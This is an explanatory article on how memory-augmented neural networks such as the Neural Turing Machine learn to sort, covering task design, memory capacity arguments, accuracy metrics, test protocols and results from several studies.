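# Learning sorting algorithms with memory-augmented neural networks

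## What sorting asks of a neural network, and why it needs memory

Sorting means putting the items of a list in order, and a sorting algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that does this for any list. Programmers have had good sorting algorithms since the middle of the twentieth century. A neural network is a large formula that turns input numbers into output numbers, using adjustable internal numbers called weights. Since 2014, researchers have also trained neural networks to sort, mostly by showing them unsorted lists with the sorted versions and having them learn a procedure from these examples. Many of these networks have an added memory that stores list items for later use, and are called memory-augmented neural networks.

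### Keys, values and ties

A list to be sorted might have five items, each a number with a colour attached: 7 red, 2 blue, 9 green, 2 amber, 4 grey. The number is the item's key, which alone determines the order. The colour is the item's value, which must stay with its key. Sorting the list from smallest key to largest gives 2 blue, 2 amber, 4 grey, 7 red, 9 green.

In a correct output, the keys never decrease and the items are exactly those of the input. The second condition matters because a network usually generates its output item by item instead of rearranging the input, so it can produce an ordered list in which one item is missing and another appears twice.

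Blue and amber both have the key 2, so either could come first in a correctly sorted list. A stable sort keeps tied items in their order of arrival, so blue stays ahead of amber. The order of ties doesn't matter for bare numbers, because equal numbers are interchangeable. When the numbers have values attached, researchers have to choose an order, because training compares the output with a single target. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) set the task that most later work copies, priority sort, in which the network returns a set of stored vectors in the order of a number attached to each. They drew those numbers from a continuous range between −1 and 1, where exact ties practically never occur. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022), Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also gave every item a position number and broke ties by putting the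 smaller position first, which for a list amounts to stable order.

### Why study a solved problem

Sorting is a useful task for studying neural networks because an experimenter knows the right answer for every possible input. The network isn't needed to sort the list. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) acknowledge in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* that the textbook method they train a network to follow already solves the problem exactly. Veličković and colleagues note that, because the answers are known, experimenters can generate as much data as they like, control how much memory an instance demands, and place test cases at a chosen distance from the training data. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) adds that a program can draw new test questions at any time, so a system's score cannot come from repeated tuning against one fixed set.

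All this makes it possible to ask whether a network has learned a rule or a statistical pattern. Suppose every training list holds 16 different integers between 1 and 512. More than 10^43 such lists exist, so a network that sorts new ones has not memorised its answers. It may still depend on how the keys in these lists are spaced. Consecutive keys in sorted order differ by about 30 on average, and pairs such as 207 and 208 are rare. A procedure that handles close keys badly would make few errors in training but would fail on lists whose keys are close together.

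In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained networks to perfect measured accuracy on 16 integers, but some of these networks could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers. A learned procedure is a shortcut if it gives right answers on the training distribution without following a generally valid algorithm. Graves and colleagues treated correct results far outside the training range as the hallmark of a learned program.

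### Three different aims

Work on "neural sorting" has different aims that are easy to confuse. One is to learn to sort from examples. In this input-output training, the network sees unsorted lists and their sorted versions but no intermediate steps, and it may learn any procedure that works. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) takes this approach and describes its network as the first known to learn sorting from such pairs alone and generalize to much longer lists.

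Another aim is to make a network execute a known algorithm. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015) explicitly aims not only to sort lists but also to test whether the network can run one particular algorithm. Training then usually includes execution traces, which record the algorithm's intermediate steps. Success is harder to judge here because, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out, all correct sorting algorithms end with the same list. A correct output therefore doesn't show that the network followed the intended steps.

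A separate line of work searches for faster conventional code. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a system named AlphaDev to build sorting routines for very short lists out of processor instructions. The widely used LLVM C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five items.

The term "sorting network" adds to the confusion because it refers to a fixed arrangement of compare-and-swap operations, an idea from the 1950s that involves no learning. Researchers can build smoothed versions of these arrangements into a neural network, which lets them train it on data where they know only the correct order. Petersen (2022), in *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms*, notes that these methods sort provably correctly, whereas a system such as the Neural Turing Machine has to learn to sort.

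### Taking the smallest, or computing a place

Selection sort is perhaps the simplest sorting algorithm to describe. It takes the smallest remaining item, writes it down, and repeats until nothing is left. It sorts the five-item list as follows.

| Step | Items remaining | Item taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 red, 2 blue, 9 green, 2 amber, 4 grey | 2 blue |
| 2 | 7 red, 9 green, 2 amber, 4 grey | 2 amber |
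| 3 | 7 red, 9 green, 4 grey | 4 grey |
| 4 | 7 red, 9 green | 7 red |
| 5 | 9 green | 9 green |

Finding the smallest of five items takes four comparisons, finding the smallest of the remaining four takes three, and so on, for a total of ten. Sorting a hundred items this way takes 4,950 comparisons, which is slow compared with good algorithms. But the procedure just repeats one action, and it uses only which of two items comes first, never the size of a key. The operation that determines which item comes first is called the comparator.

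The networks that Gatmiry and colleagues studied behave somewhat like selection sort. After writing a number, the network searches the input for the next larger one. It doesn't mark which numbers it has used, but keeps its place using the last number it wrote. This works because the researchers drew the numbers in each list without repeats. On the five-item list above, a search for the smallest key greater than 2 would go from blue to grey and skip amber, whose key is also 2.

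The other way to sort, without comparing items, is to compute an address from each item's key and put the item there. With nine boxes numbered 1 to 9, 7 red goes in box 7, 2 blue in box 2, 9 green in box 9, 2 amber in box 2 behind blue, and 4 grey in box 4. Opening the boxes in order then gives the sorted list. The Neural Turing Machine places its items in roughly this way.

The method requires knowing the range of the keys in advance. Items with equal or nearly equal keys also land in the same box, so the method needs another way to order them. Such collisions are common. If 20 keys fall at random over 128 equal boxes, at least two share a box about 79% of the time.

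The difference matters for testing because a network that only approximates one of these procedures should fail in a way specific to that procedure. If it searches for the next item, longer lists should be harder because it must distinguish that item from more alternatives with closer keys. A network that computes addresses should have trouble when keys cluster or fall outside the training range.

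### The parts of the networks

Training begins with random weights. A program feeds the network a batch of examples and measures the error of its outputs. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. This method, called gradient descent, requires the error to change smoothly with the weights. If a small change in a weight has no effect on the error or makes it jump, there is no usable slope to determine which way to move that weight.

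A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a state, a row of numbers of fixed length, from each step to the next. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) define it as a single function, applied at every step, that takes the current item and the old state and returns a new state. In plain recurrent networks, the influence of an early item tends to fade or blow up over many steps, which makes them hard to train by gradient descent. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, eases this problem with learned gates that control how much of the old state it keeps, how much of the new item it adds, and how much of the result it passes to the rest of the network.

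Even with gates, the same numbers in the state must both store what the network has read and serve as its workspace. Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) describe the state as a bottleneck for this reason in *Continuous Memory Machines*.

Attention is a way of looking things up. The network produces a query, scores every stored item by how well it matches the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the items. The part of a stored item that is compared with the query is called its "key", which is different from the keys of a sorted list. A Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, relies on attention over all its input and output so far.

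A memory-augmented network has two parts, a controller and an external memory. The controller is a neural network that determines, at each step, what to read from and write to the memory. The memory holds vectors outside the network's weights, and its size can change without changing the number of weights. Graves and colleagues compare the controller to a computer's processor and the memory to its RAM.

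Access to the memory can be soft or hard. Soft addressing reads or writes a weighted blend of all the slots. If one slot holds 4 and another holds 9, and the controller gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it reads 4.5, a number that may appear nowhere in the list. The advantage is that a small change in the weights produces a small change in the result, which gradient descent needs. Hard addressing reads or writes exactly one slot, so the controller reads either 4 or 9. The choice of slot then has no gradient to follow, so training requires a workaround.

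Some memories let the controller erase and rewrite a slot, while append-only memories, such as the text a Transformer has already processed, take new entries but never overwrite old ones. Items in an append-only memory stay in their order of arrival, so the network has to sort them when it reads. It does this through ordered retrieval, which means reading stored items one at a time in the order of their keys. With computed addresses, the network instead sorts items as it writes them, and can then read the slots in sequence.

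### Counting what a fixed state can hold

Sorting is unusually demanding for a network that reads its input once. The smallest key may come last, so the network cannot safely write its first output until it has read the whole list. A network without external memory must then hold everything it needs to produce the output in its state.

A network with a three-bit state can produce at most eight different lists, because the state has eight possible values and each leads to one output. There are 36 possible sorted lists of two different keys from 1 to 9, so the network must get at least 28 of them wrong, regardless of its weights or how long it is trained. Six bits would be enough, since they allow 64 values.

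The same count works at any scale. The number of possible sorted lists is the number of ways to choose the keys from their range, and the state needs enough bits to give each list a different value. That takes about 23,500 bits for 1,000 different 32-bit keys and about 32,180 bits for 1,400. A state made of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits, so it becomes too small just below 1,400 keys. Beyond that point, the chance of sorting a random list correctly soon becomes negligible. A larger state raises the limit, but no fixed size is enough for lists of every length.

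Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the corresponding result for copying, which means returning a string unchanged. Any model whose state is more than about one bit too small to hold the string makes errors on more than half of random strings. Sorting needs less memory than copying because the network doesn't have to store the order in which the items arrived. For the 1,000 keys above, this saves about 8,500 of 32,000 bits, but the memory required still grows with every added item.

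Sorting takes much less memory when there are only a few possible keys. Five-bit keys can take 32 values, so a network can sort them with 32 counters, one for each value. It adds one to the matching counter as each item arrives, then writes out the values in order, repeating each as many times as it was counted. For a million items, each counter needs 20 bits, which makes 640 bits in total, compared with five million for the list itself. Each counter grows by only about one bit when the list doubles in length.

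Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM can learn to count. They trained one to recognise a run of one letter followed by an equally long run of another, with runs of up to 100. It stayed accurate up to 256 and then drifted, because its counter's steps up and down did not match exactly. So a network that sorts long lists of 5-bit numbers may have learned to tally how often each number appears, without storing or retrieving any items. Tallying is not enough when each number is a key with a value attached, because a counter can record that two items had the key 2 but not that their values were blue and amber.

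The counting argument applies only to long lists. Twenty items with 32-bit keys and 8-bit values take up 800 bits, which would fit into 25 numbers of 32 bits. Ordinary LSTMs have far more room than that, so if they sort such lists badly, the cause is not a lack of capacity.

The copying experiments of Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the solutions that training finds. They trained several kinds of network on strings of up to 50 symbols until all of them copied perfectly at those lengths. On longer strings, the accuracy of the LSTM and of Mamba, a newer fixed-state design, dropped to zero almost immediately, while that of the Transformers declined much more gradually. The fixed-state networks had learned to copy only strings of the lengths used in training. Sorting could differ from copying, but a network that cannot keep the items has little chance of returning them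 in order.

The argument also assumes that the network can't reread the list. If it can reread the list for every output, selection sort needs very little working memory: the last item written, the best candidate so far, and a position for breaking ties. An external memory lets the controller reread the list, and a Transformer can reread its stored input, which grows with every item. An external memory with a fixed number of slots will still run out of space if the list is long enough. Slots can be added without adding weights, but testing is needed to find out whether a controller trained with a small memory uses a larger one correctly.

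## Defining the task and the test before training

Two research groups can both report a network that sorts 16 items even though their tasks differ quite a lot in difficulty. Each group must decide how to represent the keys, what the network should output, how many items it should return and whether keys may repeat. Some of these choices make a whole class of errors impossible, and others let a network succeed by learning something much simpler than a sorting algorithm. The choice of score matters as much, because a network can get 99.9% of items right and still get most long lists wrong.

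### How to write the keys

The network can receive a key as a real number, a row of bits, or a token, which is a symbol from a fixed vocabulary.

In *Order Matters*, Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2015) used real numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The size of such a number already indicates its place in the order, so the network has little to learn about which numbers come first. It needs more precision as lists grow, however, because the numbers lie closer together. For n random numbers, the chance that every neighbouring pair in sorted order is more than d apart is (1 − (n − 1)d)^n. Integrating this over d gives an average smallest gap of 1/(n² − 1), which is 0.042 for five numbers and 0.0045 for fifteen.

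In *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, Andrychowicz and Kurach trained a network to merge two sorted lists. They drew real-valued keys, without repeats, from the 300 multiples of 1/300, so that any two keys differed by at least 1/300, because networks cannot easily tell apart two real numbers that are very close.

For sorting, they used 5-bit keys with 5-bit values. To compare two keys, a network has to find the first bit where they differ. Precision is no longer a problem because each bit is either 0 or 1, but with only 32 possible keys, ties become common.

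Gatmiry and colleagues represented each integer as a separate token. The network therefore receives 207 and 208 as unrelated symbols and has to learn their order from examples. It can learn this only for symbols that occur in training, so an experimenter who uses tokens cannot test the network on a wider range of keys.

### What the network must return

In the original priority-sort task, the network returns the stored vectors without the numbers that determine their order. It composes each vector bit by bit, so it can output a vector that was never in the input. Vinyals and colleagues instead had their network return pointers, which are the items' positions in the input. For the list 7, 2, 9, the correct pointers in ascending order of value are 2, 1, 3.

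A network that sorts by pointing to items in its input can only output items from that input, but it may output the same one twice. *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), a review, defines a valid answer as one in which all pointers differ, and notes that nothing in the usual design enforces this, so the network has to learn it in training. An experimenter could prevent repeats by blocking each item after its first use, but the block would then keep track of used items for the network, which is part of what selection sort requires.

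The number of items to return is an important choice in defining the task. Graves and colleagues gave their network 20 vectors and asked for the 16 with the highest priority. They chose 16 to see whether the network would use a heap of depth four, a tree in which every item outranks those below it. Andrychowicz and Kurach had their network return every item.

When Regan and colleagues tested longer lists, they asked for only the four lowest of up to 50 items. A network can do this by keeping the four lowest items so far and forgetting the rest. A state of fixed size is then enough for a list of any length, so the counting argument against fixed states no longer applies. Good results on this version are evidence that a network can select items, but little evidence that it can store a long list.

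Researchers must decide whether inputs can contain ties and, if so, whether tied items must keep their input order. Andrychowicz and Kurach allowed ties and required a stable sort. Gatmiry and colleagues excluded them because their networks receive no positional information, and without it a single attention layer cannot track how many copies of a value remain to be output.

### Counting items and counting lists

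Item accuracy is the share of output positions that hold the right item. Whole-list accuracy is the share of lists with no errors. If a network gets each item right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole list of n items right with probability p^n.

| Item accuracy | 16 items | 128 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 28% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 88% | 37% |
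| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90% |

The same calculation works for bits. Andrychowicz and Kurach count a list as wrong if any bit is wrong, and they point out that a 1% error rate per bit would make 96% of 320-bit outputs wrong.

In practice, errors are seldom independent. On longer merging tests, their network got 0.03% of bits and 2.48% of lists wrong. The outputs averaged about 480 bits, so independent errors would have made about 13% of the lists wrong. The failed lists must therefore have averaged about six wrong bits each. Swapping two items with random 5-bit values changes five bits on average, so one misplaced pair per failed list would roughly account for the figures.

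One error can also put every later item in the wrong position. If a network skips the second item of a 100-item list and writes all the others in the right order, everything after the first position is one place too early, and item accuracy is about 1%. If it only swaps two neighbours in the same list, item accuracy is 98%. Both outputs count as wrong under whole-list accuracy.

The formula also helps in interpreting published results. The best networks that Vinyals and colleagues trained sorted 94% of lists of five numbers without error, 57% of lists of ten and 10% of lists of fifteen. The result for lists of five implies an accuracy of about 98.8% per item. At that accuracy, the networks would have sorted 88% of lists of ten and 83% of lists of fifteen. The larger number of items therefore explains only part of the decline. Each item also became harder to place, as one would expect when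 the closest numbers in a list of fifteen are nine times closer together than in a list of five.

Bit accuracy also has to be compared with chance, since a network that guesses random bits gets 50% of them right. On lists of 50 items, the Continuous Memory Machine of Regan and colleagues reached 72.1%, and the Differentiable Neural Computer, a successor to the Neural Turing Machine, reached 55.8%. If a network returned a share q of the items perfectly and guessed the rest, its bit accuracy would be q + (1 − q)/2. Under that assumption, the two networks returned about 44% and 12% of the items perfectly. Whole-list accuracy needs no such correction when the output is long, because the chance of guessing 16 vectors of eight bits is one in 2^128.

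### Longer lists are denser lists

Suppose a network trains on lists of 16 different integers from 1 to 256 and then has to sort 128 integers from the same range. The test list is eight times as long, and its integers are also much closer in value.

Drawing K distinct keys from the integers 1 to N leaves N − K integers unused. These lie in K + 1 spaces: one below the smallest key, one above the largest, and K − 1 between neighbouring keys. Every selection is equally likely, so each space holds the same number of unused integers on average, (N − K)/(K + 1). The gap between two neighbouring keys is one more than the number of unused integers between them, so the mean gap is (N − K)/(K + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(K + 1).

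The share of gaps equal to 1 takes a separate count. The range contains N − 1 pairs of consecutive integers. A given integer is in the list with probability K/N, and its neighbour is then also in the list with probability (K − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying these two probabilities by the number of pairs gives K(K − 1)/N expected gaps of 1. The list has K − 1 gaps in all, so the expected share is K/N. For N = 256:

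| Keys in the list | Mean gap | Share of gaps equal to 1 | Expected gaps of 1 per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.9 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 3.9 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 15.8 |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 63.5 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 255 |

A network that made errors at 1% of gaps of 1, and nowhere else, would sort about 99% of lists correctly at 16 keys but only about 53% at 128. If the share of such gaps had stayed at 6% as the lists grew, it would have sorted 92% correctly at 128 keys. Most of the decline therefore comes from the closer spacing of the keys, although on a graph of accuracy against length it would look like a failure to handle long lists.

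To separate the effect of list length from that of close keys, the experimenter can keep the training length of 16 and draw the integers from a block of 32 neighbouring values. Half of the gaps between sorted keys are then 1, as in a list of 128 drawn from the full range. A network that fails on these lists has trouble with close keys, though it may have other problems too.

A network trained on long lists can also fail on short ones, because large gaps become rare as lists grow. Gatmiry and colleagues found that every network they trained could handle gaps up to some size and then failed abruptly, and that this limit was lower for networks trained on longer lists.

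When keys may repeat and have few possible values, ties become more common instead. Suppose an experimenter draws K keys uniformly from N possible values, with repeats allowed. Each value is missing from the list with probability (1 − 1/N)^K, so the list contains D = N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^K) different values on average. After sorting, the key changes in D − 1 of the K − 1 neighbouring pairs on average, and the other K − D pairs are ties. The expected share of ties is therefore (K − D)/(K − 1).

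With 5-bit keys, that share is 22% for 16 items, 37% for 32 and 76% for 128. Andrychowicz and Kurach trained on lists of up to 32 items and tested on lists of up to 128. In a 32-item list, each key that occurred had about 1.6 items on average. In a 128-item list it had about four, and the network had to return all of them in their input order. Longer lists were therefore a harder test of stability, but they also contained nearly all 32 keys, so the network could almost predict which key came next.

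### A historical case: sorting five letters

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, in one of the largest tests of this kind. They wanted to see whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which networks generalise to longer inputs. The hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to process them: no extra memory, a stack with only the top entry accessible, or a tape with every entry accessible.

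One of the tasks was bucket sort. The input was a string of the digits 0 to 4, and the output was the same digits in ascending order, so 421302214 became 011222344. Blank symbols followed each input, one for each digit of output, and the network produced its output during these blanks without seeing the digits it had already produced. Training strings had 1 to 40 digits, and test strings had 41 to 500. The networks trained for a million steps on fresh batches of 128 strings.

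The score was item accuracy averaged over the test lengths. For each type of network, the researchers reported the best result from 10 seeds and several training settings, and counted 90% as success. They used the best result because they wanted to know whether a type of network could learn the right algorithm at all. An appendix gives the averages.

| Network | Best score | Mean over seeds (± standard deviation) |
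|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.3% | 79.4 ± 21.9% |
| LSTM with a stack | 99.2% | 81.7 ± 19.9% |
| Transformer | 91.9% | 35.7 ± 23.1% |
| Plain recurrent network with a stack | 78.1% | 56.6 ± 16.2% |
| Plain recurrent network with a tape | 70.7% | 33.6 ± 12.8% |
| Plain recurrent network | 27.9% | 22.5 ± 3.6% |

According to the hierarchy, the tape network should succeed on tasks at this level. It came first on most of them, often scoring 100%, but on sorting it did worse than an LSTM with no external memory.

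The small alphabet explains this result, because an LSTM can sort five letters with five counters. Delétang and colleagues examined the plain network with a stack and found that it was counting too. It kept tallies on the stack, raising them while reading and lowering them while writing. The ranking might have been quite different if the letters had values attached or if there had been thousands of possible keys.

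The five-letter alphabet also lets a network score well without sorting. Delétang and colleagues give the chance level as 20%, the accuracy of guessing letters at random. A network that ignores the input letters and divides its output into five equal blocks, zeros first and fours last, does much better. If all letters are equally likely, their true counts differ from n/5 by an amount that grows only with the square root of the length n, so the blocks are wrong in about 1.42/√n of the positions. That makes them 78% right at 41 letters and 94% right at 500. The average over the test lengths is about 90%, which is the threshold for success and barely below the Transformer's best score.

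The LSTM's 99.3% is well above that level, but it is still an item accuracy. At the average test length of about 270 letters, it means about two wrong letters per string on average. These errors could be spread across most strings or concentrated in a few.

The set-up also affected the scores. When Delétang and colleagues let the networks see their own earlier output, the Transformer's best score fell to 40.4% and the LSTM's to 92.9%. They attribute the Transformer's drop to the fact that each position in this version can attend only to earlier ones. In another experiment, they trained Transformers of five depths for ten million steps instead of one million. Scores on long strings fell at every depth, from 93.0% to 65.1% in the deepest network.

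### A test protocol

A better protocol varies one thing at a time and sets the rules before training. For a network trained on lists of 16 different integers from 1 to 256, the test lists could be as follows.

| Test lists | How to build them | What a failure would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 16 integers, drawn as in training | Training has not finished |
| Longer | 20, 32, 64, 128 and 256 integers from the full range | Trouble with length, close keys or both |
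| Dense | 16 integers from a random block of 32 | Trouble with close keys |
| Consecutive | A shuffled run of 16 integers | The same trouble at its most severe |
| Wide gap | 16 integers with one long empty stretch between two of them | Trouble finding a distant next key |
| Many duplicates | 16 draws, with repeats, from four values | Lost or extra copies |
| Sorted and reversed | Training lists in rising and in falling order | Dependence on the order of arrival |

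Random sampling will not produce the special lists. Gatmiry and colleagues calculated that a fully consecutive list of 32 integers from 1 to 256 appears in training with a frequency of about 10^−39. A random list of 16 different keys is already sorted about once in 21 trillion draws. If a network was trained on lists without repeats, duplicates fall outside its task, so a failure on them shows a limit of the learned procedure rather than a fault in the training. If the task attaches values to the keys, duplicate keys should carry different values so that the test can detect a loss of stability.

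Each longer length needs its own score, because an average over lengths from 41 to 500 letters can hide the length at which a network starts to fail. If the network has an external memory, the experimenter also has to state whether the memory grows with the list. Delétang and colleagues enlarged their stacks and tapes for longer strings, while Regan and colleagues kept 26 memory slots for lists of up to 50 items.

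Every row of results should report both whole-list accuracy and item accuracy, because whole-list accuracy can reach zero early and then no longer distinguishes a network that misplaces two items from one that writes nonsense. The number of test lists limits what a perfect score can establish. If a network makes no errors on n lists, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Andrychowicz and Kurach used 2,500 lists, so the bound would be 0.12%. The 0.04% error they report for sorting at training lengths corresponds to one incorrect list.

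An experiment needs several seeds because the same recipe can produce networks that behave differently on longer lists. In one baseline setting of Gatmiry and colleagues, 26 of 100 seeds led to the kind of solution that generalises. At that rate, an experimenter would have a 41% chance of missing it with three seeds and a 5% chance with ten. Experimenters should report the results for all seeds and base any choice among them on lists of the training length. The Transformer's 91.9% on bucket sort, by contrast, was the best of 150 runs (10 seeds, three learning rates and five ways of encoding position), and the researchers picked it by its score on the long strings themselves.

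## Memory read and written by soft attention

The Neural Turing Machine, which Graves and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses soft addressing for every read and write, so gradient descent can train the whole system. But every read returns a mixture of the contents of several slots, and every write slightly changes slots that it should leave alone. To sort with such a memory, a network must learn to concentrate each access on a few slots.

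### Reading, erasing and adding

The memory is a table with one row per slot. In the sorting experiment it has 128 slots of 20 numbers each. The controller reaches it through heads, which are groups of outputs that each direct one read or one write per step. Every head produces a weighting w, which gives each slot a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. If M(i) is the content of slot i, a read returns the weighted average

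r = w(1)M(1) + w(2)M(2) + … + w(128)M(128).

A write head also produces an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. The write replaces the content of every slot i with

M(i) × (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a,

multiplying number by number. If a slot's weight is 1 and e consists of ones, the new vector replaces the old one completely. If the weight is 0, nothing changes. Anything in between leaves a mixture. A write that erases fully but puts 4% of its weight on a neighbouring slot leaves that neighbour with 96% of its old content, and after twenty such writes only 44% would remain.

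### How a head finds its slot

A head can look for a slot by its content or by its position. The Neural Turing Machine combines both methods in four steps.

It begins with the content. The head produces a query k and compares it with every slot by cosine similarity, written K here, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A positive number β, also chosen by the controller, determines how strongly the best match dominates:

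c(i) = exp(βK(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(βK(k, M(j))).

Next, a gate g between 0 and 1 mixes this weighting with the one that the head used at the previous step:

u(i) = g·c(i) + (1 − g)·w_previous(i).

With g at 0, the head ignores content and continues from where it was. The third operation shifts the weighting along the slots. The controller gives each allowed shift a weight s, for example 0.9 for moving one slot forward and 0.1 for staying put, and the result is

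v(i) = Σⱼ u(j)·s(i − j).

The slots form a circle, so a shift past the last one leads back to the first. Finally, the head sharpens the weighting by raising it to a power γ of at least 1 and rescaling it:

w(i) = v(i)^γ / Σⱼ v(j)^γ.

In this example, four slots hold (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The head was on slot 4 at the previous step. Its query is now (1, 0), with β = 5, g = 0.9, the shift weights given above and γ = 3.

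| Weighting after | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content look-up | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Mixing with the previous step | 0.655 | 0.241 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Shift | 0.155 | 0.613 | 0.217 | 0.014 |
| Sharpening | 0.015 | 0.943 | 0.042 | 0.000 |

The query matches slot 1, and the shift moves the focus to slot 2. The read returns (0.77, 0.61), which is close to the stored (0.8, 0.6). Without sharpening, it would have returned (0.63, 0.59).

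Sharpening matters even more when a head steps through many slots in a row. Graves and colleagues give an example in which a shift puts 0.8 on the intended move and 0.1 on each side of it, spreading a sharp focus over three slots. After 16 such shifts without sharpening, less than a quarter of the weight would still be on the right slot. Yang and Rush (2016) point out in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines* that a soft shift generally has no inverse, so shifting back blurs the focus further instead of restoring it.

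### Twenty vectors in, sixteen out

Graves and colleagues trained two Neural Turing Machines and an ordinary LSTM on priority sort, a task in which the network receives 20 binary vectors and must output the 16 with the highest priority. One Neural Turing Machine had an LSTM controller, and the other had a feedforward controller, which carries no state of its own from one step to the next.

| Network | Parallel heads | Trainable weights |
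|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine, feedforward controller | 8 | 508,305 |
| Neural Turing Machine, LSTM controller | 5 | 269,038 |
| LSTM alone, three layers of 128 units | none | 384,424 |

The learning curves plot each network's error, in bits per list, during training. Both Neural Turing Machines did substantially better than the LSTM. The version with the LSTM controller had about 30% fewer weights than the LSTM alone, so extra weights do not explain its advantage. By the counting argument above, an LSTM's state could also hold a list of this length. The external memory seems to have made it easier for training to find a working procedure.

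Sorting needed more heads than the other tasks. Copying a sequence took one head, while a feedforward controller needed eight for its best sorting results. Graves and colleagues suggest this is because a feedforward controller with one read head can read only one stored vector per step, so it can transform that vector but cannot compare it with another. An LSTM controller can keep an earlier read in its own state, which may be why it needed only five heads.

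### A place for every priority

To find out how the network sorted, Graves and colleagues recorded where it wrote each vector. They suspected that a vector's priority determined its location, so they fitted a linear function of priority to the observed locations. The fitted locations closely matched the observed ones. During output, the network read the locations in increasing order.

This is much closer to sorting by computed address than to sorting by comparison. The network writes each vector as it arrives, before seeing the rest of the list, and chooses the location mainly by the vector's priority. Two parts of the addressing could produce the linear pattern. The controller could find a fixed starting slot and shift from it by a distance that depends on the priority. It could also look up a slot by content, because the memory starts each list filled with learned values that could serve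 as labels.

However, the linear fit cannot be the whole procedure. If 20 vectors are spread over all 128 slots, at least 108 slots stay empty, and the read head has to jump about six slots on average to reach the next vector. The jumps are uneven, and the network has only one step per output, so it cannot move forward one slot at a time. If the line covers only about 20 slots, the jumps are short, but most vectors have to share a slot with another. The additional heads may supply the rest of the procedure, for instance by reading several places at once.

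Close priorities are a problem for any such scheme. With 128 slots for priorities from −1 to 1, each slot covers a range of about 0.016. When two vectors fall into the same slot, a full erase destroys the earlier one, and without an erase the slot holds their sum. The two vectors can't be recovered from that sum, because different pairs can produce the same one: 1010 and 1100 add up to 2110, and so do 1110 and 1000. The network could write the later vector to a nearby slot instead, but then it would have to detect that the first slot was taken and compare the two priorities to determine which was higher.

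The problem gets worse as the list gets longer. For a list of n vectors with random priorities, if the line uses all 128 slots as evenly as possible, the chance that a vector shares its slot is 1 − (127/128)^(n−1).

| Vectors in the list | Share that collide with another |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 26% |
| 60 | 37% |
| 128 | 63% |

Short lists with clustered priorities are just as difficult. If all 20 priorities lie between 0 and 0.2, they fall into at most 14 slots, so at least six vectors go to a slot that is already occupied. Adding slots would not help a trained network, because the controller has learned the slope of the line and would keep writing to the same stretch of memory. It would need further training to spread the same priorities over more slots.

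### Tests on longer lists

Graves and colleagues tested networks on longer inputs than they were trained on for copying, repeated copying and a recall task, but not for sorting. In the copying test, a network trained on up to 20 vectors reproduced 120 with few errors, the worst of which was a duplicated vector that pushed all later ones back one place. That result depends on moving a head forward one slot at a time, so it is weak evidence about sorting, where the network has to place each vector according to its priority.

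Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) later re-ran the sorting experiment in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, comparing the Neural Turing Machine with a version whose controller can switch between two sets of weights. They saw the same pattern of writing by priority, and found that the new network mostly used one set of weights while storing the vectors and the other while returning them. Their sorting test still used 20 input vectors but required the network to return all 20 instead of 16. The best of five Neural Turing Machines averaged 24.41 wrong bits per list, and the best of the new networks averaged 20.00.

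These are poor results if the vectors had eight bits, as in the original copying task. A network that returned the usual 16 vectors perfectly and guessed the other four would get only 16 bits wrong on average. If the network stored all 20 vectors in order, it would only have to keep reading for four more steps. But the four vectors with the lowest priorities never affected the score during training, so training did not reward storing them properly, and the network's errors need not come from a failure to sort.

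Yang and Rush tested priority sort on longer lists, up to twice the training length. Their memory stores each new entry at a point on a plane or sphere instead of in a numbered slot, and a read weights the entries by their distance from the head. Two close priorities can so have separate addresses, although a read near both would still blend them. For comparison, they trained an LSTM without external memory, a memory with content look-up only, and a simplified Neural Turing Machine that could also shift its head. The LSTM sorted none of the longer lists correctly and got at most about half of the symbols right. The other two got more than half of the symbols right on priority sort, and they generalised about equally well across the tasks, so the ability to shift the head added little to content look-up in this simplified form.

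In *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a network on lists of up to about 10 symbols, each with a priority, and tested it on lists from one symbol longer to about eight times as long. The network stores the input once and then reads it through binary addresses. These addresses start from a random number for each training list, so training covers the whole range of addresses even though the lists are short. The network chooses one item by soft attention over the addresses, and can then use that item's content to look up a related one, as selection sort might require.

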